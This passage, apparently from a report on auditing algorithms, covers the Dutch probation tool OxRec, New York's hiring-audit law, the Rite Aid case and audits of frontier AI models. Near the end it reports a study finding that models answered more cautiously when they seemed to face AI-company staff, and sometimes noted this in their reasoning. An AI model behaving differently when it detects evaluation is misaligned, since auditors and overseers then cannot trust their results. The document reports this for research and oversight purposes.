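To estimate the effect, the inspectorate calculated the risk for every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, once following the developers' publications and once following the service's software. The second calculation, like the software, left out migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis, both of which were in the original model.

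| Result | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 percentage points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 percentage points | 0.8 points |

About 21% of the combinations ended up in a different category for general reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending. An MP later rounded the first figure to "about a quarter", but it is a more serious misreading to treat these figures as shares of real people, because the simulation gives a very rare combination of characteristics the same weight as a common one. Multiplying 21% by 43,500 therefore doesn't show that about 9,000 people a year got the wrong category. The real share could be higher or lower.

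The simulation counts a result as wrong if it differs from the one the developers intended, whether or not the person went on to reoffend. The intended calculation uses migration background, which the service had left out because treating people differently by ethnicity would conflict with the Dutch constitution. Some of the measured error therefore comes from an omission that the service had good reason to make. Simulating each fault separately would have shown how much of the error this omission caused.

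### Old data and a different population

Even with correct software, OxRec would have been a poor fit. Its parameters come from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners held at some time between 2001 and 2009, but the Dutch service applied them to people on probation and to suspects who had not been convicted. The inspectorate also found that the service defined 11 of the 13 characteristics differently from the developers. For example, the developers counted people as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas the service also counted volunteering and looking after children.

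Before the launch, the developers tested OxRec on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. It greatly overestimated their risk of reoffending, so the developers lowered everyone's results by the same factor, without retraining the model. OxRec also ranked people less accurately than it had in Sweden. The chance that a person who reoffended had a higher score than one who didn't was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden and 0.5 for random guessing.

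The Dutch data had no information on severe mental illness, so the software treated everyone as having none. OxRec therefore gave people with psychosis a lower risk than its developers intended. It also applied 30.75% of the parameter for migration background to everyone, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had such a background.

The inspectorate would rather have retrained the model without the missing characteristics. That makes sense for mental illness, but without migration background, a retrained model may shift some of the effect onto correlated characteristics such as neighbourhood. Giving everyone the same value at least avoids that.

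### Possible discrimination and missing privacy assessments

The law professor Gijs van Dijck warned in 2020 that the neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity. The service judged that there was no discrimination and took no steps in the next five years to measure or prevent it. The inspectorate applied the rules of the Dutch human rights institute, which classes both neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. An organisation may use such a characteristic only if it meets strict conditions, including showing that the characteristic substantially improves the predictions and that no reasonable alternative exists.

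The service had not compared OxRec with and without the two characteristics. It had argued that the neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0% to 2% on average. Such a small effect limits the possible harm, but it also makes the score very hard to justify. The inspectorate concluded that using the two characteristics in this way was prohibited, but it did not establish that any particular person had suffered discrimination.

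European privacy law requires a data protection impact assessment for algorithms that profile people. The service had none for any of the four. Its assessment of the advisory process as a whole did not mention the algorithms. It did better on transparency. The formula was public, every advisory report gave the OxRec result, and the inspectors found 97 published court rulings that referred to one.

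### How probation workers used the score

The service's policy was that OxRec should support workers' judgement, not replace it. Workers could depart from its result if they gave reasons. Their final assessment matched OxRec's in 78% of cases, which on its own doesn't prove automation bias.

Other evidence gave the inspectorate more cause for concern. The software showed workers the OxRec result immediately before they entered their own conclusion. A training podcast told workers that their unaided judgement was as reliable as a coin toss, and suggested adjusting it when OxRec's percentage was close to the next category. Some of the five workers interviewed said the score counted as much as their own assessment, or settled doubtful cases. Others said they still had to justify their conclusion in full and could disagree with the score. Nobody had explained the model well enough for them to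 recognise the people for whom it was unreliable, such as those with psychosis.

Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter from the state secretary for justice to parliament, gives the service's reply that OxRec was an aid that acted as a "mirror" for the worker's judgement. The service accepted that it would have to keep explaining this to staff. It used an algorithm because it wanted to stop workers relying on gut feeling. But OxRec would work better as a check on their judgement if workers, like the employer's recruiters, recorded their own conclusion first.

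### The dispute over whether OxRec is AI

The service told the inspectors that OxRec wasn't AI because it doesn't keep learning. The inspectorate disagreed, because under the EU AI Act an AI system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. It matters more that the system infers how to produce its output, and OxRec's parameters came from supervised machine learning on the Swedish data. The inspectorate did not class the three tools for sexual offences as AI, because people had devised the points in them.

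The inspectorate's reading is more convincing, because the service relied on a feature that the definition makes optional. That reading also makes human review legally important, because the Act bans using profiling alone to predict whether a person will commit a crime. OxRec falls outside the ban because a worker makes the final assessment, so the inspectorate classed it as high-risk, with most duties applying from 2 August 2030. That exception would be harder to defend if workers merely copied the score.

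The service has since agreed to examine whether the Act applies. The pause did not depend on the answer, because a swapped formula is wrong whether or not the software counts as AI.

### From the warning to the pause

The inspectorate warned the service's directors in July 2025. Its final report in December advised repairing all the implementation faults as soon as possible, and halting OxRec temporarily if that couldn't be done soon. The advice was not binding, and no stop condition agreed beforehand set a deadline. The inspectorate had not studied how a halt would affect the service's work, and the service had told it that the effects would be very harmful.

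The service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, it would have made about 25,000 assessments in those seven months. MP Struijs asked in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026) why nobody had stopped it sooner. State secretary Van Bruggen answered that a pause affected many employees' daily work, that new working arrangements took time, and that stopping earlier had not been considered responsible.

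Some preparation was necessary because courts still needed advice, but that doesn't explain why the service couldn't restrict OxRec in the meantime. The service could have told workers and judges in July about the known faults, or had someone recalculate the score by hand in serious cases.

During the pause, workers still assess the risk of reoffending with a structured questionnaire that covers nine areas, such as housing, finances and addiction. They have a colleague check the result instead of comparing it with OxRec. The service arranged this with the prosecutors, the courts and the prison service. A colleague can notice a missing fact or a weak argument but may share the worker's prejudices. The service should therefore also measure how well peer review works, so that it knows whether restarting OxRec would be an improvement.

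### Advice the service had already given

The justice ministry said nobody could establish afterwards whether the faults had changed the advice, let alone the sentences, because a worker's judgement cannot be reconstructed. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), the MP Coenradie asked whether anyone was known to have wrongly received a harsher punishment because of an algorithm. Van Bruggen said no, but this offers little reassurance because the government considers such cases impossible to identify.

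The ministry is right that nobody can rerun a judgement, but the service could recalculate the scores if it still has the information its workers entered. It could run that information through corrected software and list everyone whose category changes. It could then first review people still in prison or under supervision, and cases in which the worker's conclusion had matched the wrong category. This wouldn't prove that a judge would have decided differently, but it would show which cases deserve another look. Neither the letter nor the two sets of answers mentions a plan to do this, or to inform the people whom OxRec had assessed.

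### Why three algorithms stayed in use

The service kept STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, the tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. It used them about 1,500, 1,100 and 400 times a year, respectively. The inspectorate had found no coding mistakes in these tools and a lower risk of discrimination, and workers could see how many points each answer added. Given the inspectorate's conclusions, the ministry considered a pause unnecessary, though the improvement programme also covers these tools.

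There is little evidence, however, that these tools work in the Netherlands. Researchers had tested STATIC-99R on Dutch men using data from 1995 to 2002, but had not checked whether its risk levels matched actual reoffending. The service had no Dutch test of STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007. Workers' conclusions matched the results of these tools in 82.1% of cases, more often than they matched OxRec's. So the inspectorate had proof that OxRec was faulty, but no evidence either way about STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007. Keeping them is defensible if the service sets a date for testing them, but the letter gives no date.

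Sometimes an auditor's objection concerns only one part of a system. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the Dutch benefits agency still uses an algorithm that the Netherlands Court of Audit criticised in May 2025. The algorithm looks for parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that the agency can offer them help. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. The Court worried that staff investigating misuse could read the notes from the agency's conversations with these parents. Closing the investigators' access to the notes would address that objection directly, whereas halting the algorithm would leave some parents without help.

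### What OxRec needs before a restart

The service wants to use OxRec again once it has made all the improvements, because it thinks the tool helps efficiency and consistency. The ministry listed the work: a full verification of the software before any restart, a privacy impact assessment, a study of possible discrimination, and a protocol for regular evaluation. According to Van Bruggen's answers to Coenradie, the service will remove a characteristic only if it leads to unjustified distinctions, and probation workers and academics will take part. Van Bruggen expected to update parliament in autumn 2026. By early December, neither the service nor the ministry appeared to have announced a restart.

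These plans describe tasks but set no results that OxRec has to achieve. The software condition is easy to make precise, since an independent recalculation should match on every test case. The accuracy condition needs a numerical limit and recent Dutch data. The service doesn't have to wait two years for that data, because it has used OxRec since 2018 and the two-year period has already ended for most of the people it assessed. However, treatment or supervision may have prevented some of them from reoffending, which would make a correct prediction look too high.

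### A halt ordered from outside

The probation service chose to pause OxRec and can restart it. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid lost that choice in December 2023, when it settled a case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had fed it poor-quality images and had not monitored false matches. Staff followed, searched or accused customers the system had wrongly identified. False matches were more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid disputed the allegations.

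The order banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them, so it couldn't switch the old system back on when the ban ended. Before using any other automated biometric security system, it would have to set up a programme to test and monitor that system. It would also have to tell customers when it added them to a database or acted against them because of a match, and stop using the system if it couldn't control the risks.

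These terms are much firmer than the ones for OxRec, and people affected by a future system would at least have found out about it. But Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition in 2020, more than three years before the order, so the order prevented a restart rather than ending the harm. Once the images and algorithms are deleted, nobody can rerun old matches to find out who else was wrongly accused. A regulator that wants the company to delete its data but also wants to keep that check possible should have the evidence copied and sealed first.

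## Judging whether an audit can be trusted

Suppose the employer publishes the verdict on its hiring model. Rejected applicants and most of the software company's other customers can't rerun the tests, so they have to judge the audit by how the auditor got the job, what the report contains and what happens next. The table applies six questions to the hiring audit.

| Question | Answer for the hiring audit | What would weaken trust |
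|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | The employer, at a fixed fee | A bonus if the model passes |
| Who chose the scope? | The auditor, who listed the exclusions | The software company ruled out inconvenient parts |
| What access did the auditor get? | The scoring model, the logs and the recruiters, but not the outside language model's training data | A demonstration and a folder of policies |
| Would another auditor reach the same result? | Unknown | A second team reached a different verdict from the same evidence |
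| What did the auditor publish? | The conditions, sample sizes, intervals and undetermined criteria | Only the word "passed" |
| Must anyone act on it? | The employer halts the model on day 30 if a retest fails | The report goes to a manager who may ignore it |

### Who pays and who sets the scope

The client pays for the audit, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. That reason is stronger when the client provides a larger share of the auditor's income. A firm that earns $2 million a year, $800,000 of it from one client, would lose 40% of its income if that client left. A firm with 20 clients that each pay $800,000 would lose only 5%. How far an audit can be trusted also depends on who can dismiss the auditor and whether the same firm helped design the system.

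New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor. The city's rules exclude anyone who helped develop, use or distribute the tool, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a financial interest in either. The employer may still choose the auditor and pay the fee.

An honest auditor can produce a misleading report if the client narrows the scope. If the software company commissioned an audit of the scores alone, the report might be accurate and still miss most of the faults in the hiring system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's law lets employers exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose the choice. If an employer left out its worst month, readers would know that a month was missing but not what had happened in it.

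The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that badly designed outside assessment may protect AI companies more than people. For example, a company could answer a complaint about its recruiters with a favourable report about its scores.

Much of the published comment on AI audits comes from people who sell them. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls for minimum qualifications for assessors and for accreditation where appropriate. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from such rules. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) criticise the data requirements and impact ratios in New York's law. They work for Eticas, which developed a software tool for complying with that law. Their arguments may still be right, and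 readers can check some of them.

### New York City's hiring law in practice

New York City's law requires a new bias audit every year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined the law from a job seeker's position. For the study, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them (under 5%) and notices to applicants from 13. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law by not posting an audit, because some may not have used a tool that the law covers. The title refers to the resulting problem that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is violating the law or exempt from it.

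Employers have a lot of room to decide that they are exempt. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, the tool's output must be the only factor in a decision, the most important one, or the one that overrides other conclusions. The employer in the invented example clearly met this test before the restriction, when recruiters didn't have to review rejections. But if recruiters gave the score slightly less weight than the CV, the employer could decide that it needed no audit, and nobody outside the company could check.

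This discretion may also explain why nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.80. Employers with worse results could have concluded that the law didn't apply to them. The published audits therefore can't show how fair the city's hiring tools are in general.

*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from DCWP, the enforcing department, explains that employers may not use such a tool unless they have had it audited and given the required notices. The law doesn't require them to stop using the tool if the audit finds a low impact ratio, although discrimination law still applies.

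#### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had identified one problem in the 32 published bias audits it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department hadn't used its workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

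The department relied mainly on complaints, but it had received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, only three reached the right place. The department also had trouble spotting violations by employers who disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025).

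The law allows penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation that lasted a year could cost an employer almost $550,000. But *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reported that the city had brought no enforcement actions by September 2024, more than a year after the law took effect.

The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training, written procedures and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by the law firm DLA Piper and the consultants Timko and Schmidt, tells employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. The law firm and the consultants have a commercial reason to say so, since stricter enforcement would bring more work to firms that help with compliance.

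The city's response to an earlier audit gives some reason for doubt. In 2023 the Comptroller criticised how city agencies managed their own AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that, three years later, the city had only partly carried out the audit's recommendations and still had no complete list of the AI tools its agencies used.

### Whether another auditor would reach the same result

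If two competent auditors would reach different verdicts on the same system, the employer could choose the auditor likely to give the more favorable one. New York's law leaves much to the auditor's discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists the choices left to auditors, including how they get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. For example, given the hiring model's impact ratio of 0.75, one auditor could correctly report that it fails the four-fifths rule and another that the difference between men and women isn't statistically significant.

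Percentage agreement can make auditors look more consistent than they are. Suppose two teams separately assess the hiring system on 40 criteria. Each finds 4 failures, but only one appears on both lists, so the teams agree on just one of the seven failures found. They still agree on 34 of the 40 criteria, or 85%. Because each team passes 90% of the criteria, they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17.

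The Comptroller's review of the 32 bias audits comes closest to a real test of whether reviewers agree, because two public bodies examined the same documents under the same rules. If the 17 potential problems came from 17 different documents, including the one in which the city found a problem, the two reviewers agreed on only 16 of the 32, for a kappa of about 0.06. Agreement would be higher if the problems were concentrated in a few documents. The comparison also concerned compliance with publication and audit rules, which should be easier to judge than a whole AI system.

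#### Early tests of an assurance framework

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) aims to make assessments more consistent by giving every assessor the same materials. A matrix sets out who is responsible for what at each stage, from the initial case for building the system to monitoring it in use. The assessor then interviews each group, including end users and people the system affects, with a standard set of questions. The assessor uses a rubric to compare the system with best practice, covering both how it was built and what it does, and then presents the results and recommends improvements using a report template adapted from business accounting.

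The researchers tried the framework on two real systems, one that tagged business documents at a large private company and one that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six practitioners with experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the framework is comprehensive, works in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. They learned that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

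These results are encouraging for a prototype, but they are weak evidence that an outside firm could rely on it. The framework's designers carried out both trials themselves, and the practitioners gave opinions about its usefulness without trying it on their own systems. The study did not measure whether two independent teams would give the same system the same rating. Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies.

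The framework is also meant to be more constructive than a conventional audit. That suits a system under development, where an early suggestion can prevent expensive repairs. It is riskier when the question is whether a deployed system must stop, because assessors who gave advice would later be judging it.

For the hiring audit, the employer could pay a second firm to repeat a small part of the work. The firm would judge a random tenth of the criteria from the first auditor's evidence, without seeing that auditor's findings, and then trace its own sample of decisions. Disagreement over the same evidence would suggest that the criteria were vague. If the two samples gave very different results, the log might be incomplete or one auditor might have chosen cases badly.

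### Audits of frontier models

Lawmakers have started to require or organise audits of frontier model developers. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes measures that three states enacted in 2026. The coalition is an advocacy group that offered input on the Illinois bill and testified on the California bills.

| State | Measure | What it does | Next step |
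|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access, keeping records and publication | Developers have to find qualified auditors |
| California | SB 813 | Tells a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verifiers | The groups write the standards |
| California | AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits | Auditors register |
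| Virginia | HB 797 | Tells a legislative commission to recommend how to license auditors | Legislators may consider a licensing bill in early 2027 |

Only Illinois requires developers to undergo an audit. It also requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it every year, which gives the auditor something to check. But Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law describes a profession that doesn't yet exist. California and Virginia are trying to create that profession first. California's register will identify auditors and could let the state exclude bad ones. Until the working groups finish, though, buyers will have no state standard for judging an audit's quality.

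#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that those controls work and that problems are fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved.

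The accord creates no legal duty. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms similarly. Desai objects that the two-page accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

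*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to a set of deadlines in December. By 31 December 2026, each must hire an external auditor, form an internal monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

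A company writes the standards that its auditor will check, and it may hire the auditor a month before it has them. An auditor could truthfully report that a company met every standard even if the standards were too weak to stop a dangerous model. Readers of the first reports should therefore look at the standards before the verdict. The accord also lacks a stop condition, so an auditor who found that the controls had failed would report to the board committee but couldn't require the company to withdraw anything.

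#### Keeping up with new releases

Gomez and colleagues cite figures from 2024 of roughly 110 days between major frontier releases. At that rate, an annual audit of the latest model would describe a superseded model for about 255 days of the year. If the audit took two months, the model would be more than halfway through its time as the latest version when the report came out.

Auditing more often is expensive. Gomez and colleagues note that audits of models need scarce specialists, repeated tests and access to the development process, and can delay a release. Audits of access controls, logging and incident response need less specialised skills and seldom delay a launch. A developer could therefore have an outside auditor examine its release procedure, including who can block a launch, once a year, and have every new model tested under that procedure.

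Desai describes a scheme that combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with certification of its AI agents, and repeats the technical tests every quarter. With releases 110 days apart, each version would get at least one test, but it could be in use for up to three months before then. Tying the test to the release would close that gap, as long as the auditor tests the exact version the company releases.

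Frontier models may also behave differently during an audit. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, that kept the tasks the same but changed whom the model appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI company. Unlike newer models, older ones sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person.

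Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't let anyone anticipate new problems. An auditor needs both samples of ordinary use and deliberate tests. The samples can reveal whether the model behaves worse than it did in the tests, and the tests can reveal dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet occurred in ordinary use.

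### Internal auditors, outside auditors and government evaluators

#### Internal auditors

Gomez and colleagues argue for an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. Such a team can have unrestricted access, work all year and examine sensitive material without it leaving the company. Current outside checks mostly cover particular capabilities, such as skill at hacking, or general information security. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that these checks cover how the company is run or whether it follows its own safety framework. Outside checks also largely miss risks from models that staff use internally before release.

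Internal auditors depend on the company for their salaries and careers, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that independence may be hard to preserve in a fast-moving company led by its founder. They suggest that an internal chief audit executive could bring in outside specialists to test employees' conclusions, while the most sensitive evidence stays with employees. That would help only if the chief executive needs the board's agreement to dismiss the head of audit. The public would also need to see the results, or at least learn how many serious findings remained open.

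#### Outside auditors

Outside auditors have careers beyond the company, and a contract can give them the right to publish. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier AI companies. Krywko reports that the evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

Chiodo considers the plan naive. He argues that auditors mainly need access to people, because an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them can't get anything done. But he also worries that auditors who have desks at the company and go out for drinks with its staff will become friends with them and find them hard to criticise. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". The two concerns conflict because auditors can't question staff closely without spending time with them. Rotating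 the auditors every few months would be a reasonable compromise, although each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information. Amodei said the company couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. But Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. A company could address this by letting someone independent rule on each redaction and publishing the number of redactions and the reason for each.

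Finding enough auditors may be harder. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can properly check that role. The people with those skills are the ones AI companies most want to hire.

#### Government evaluators

A government evaluator doesn't need the company's fees and can handle classified information. In May 2026 several developers agreed to give the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. In June President Trump signed an order letting the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, although developers take part voluntarily (Newsday, 2026). The reviews concern national security, so they probably wouldn't cover errors in job screening.

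Government evaluators face political pressure instead of commercial pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the government's evaluation centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. That alone doesn't show that anyone changed a test result, but it makes the results harder to trust when the White House has a public position on how a company should behave.

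Secrecy makes this worse. In September, a group of policy advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to publish the framework for the reviews. There are good reasons to withhold a test that could help somebody build a weapon, but they don't justify withholding the rules on who conducts a review, what a developer must provide and what happens after a bad result.

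A public body can be independent of the company and still lack competence. New York City's department had no stake in the 32 bias audits it reviewed, yet it found only one problem. For frontier models, it would make sense for internal auditors to look for faults continuously, outside auditors to check their work and publish their findings, and a government body with technical staff to receive the serious findings. Only the government could be given the power to halt a model against the developer's wishes, as the bills before Congress propose.

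### Whether audits give false reassurance

A weak audit can be worse than none if it leads people to stop asking questions. An employer might skip its own tests before buying a hiring tool because the vendor's website mentions an independent audit. Diakopoulos argues that an audit has more force when the company can't easily attack its methods, and that a good report is clear about the auditor's questions, the thresholds and the limits of the data.

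Audits have sometimes changed what companies do. In 2018, the Gender Shades study tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The software did worst on women with darker skin. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test later in 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't tested, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women, respectively.

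The timing and the contrast with Amazon and Kairos suggest that the audit had an effect, although this wasn't a controlled experiment and the three companies might have improved their software anyway. The auditors had no power over the companies, but they named them, published a specific fault that others could check, and later measured the repair. The companies also had customers who could switch to a competitor.

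Publication seems to have mattered in the Netherlands too, where the probation service paused OxRec on the day the inspectorate's report came out, seven months after a private warning. In New York, Columbia News Service found that some employers had stopped using automated hiring tools even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. This doesn't necessarily help applicants, since the employers may have returned to their earlier process, which nobody has to audit and which may have made more mistakes.

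Job applicants have less influence than customers because they can't take their business elsewhere, and most never learn why an employer rejected them. An audit of a hiring tool therefore depends more on someone having a duty to act on it. The employer in the invented example has agreed to halt its model on day 30 if a retest fails, but no regulator receives the report, and the employer could break its promise. If it publishes the date and the pass marks, applicants and journalists can at least ask on day 31 whether the model is still running.
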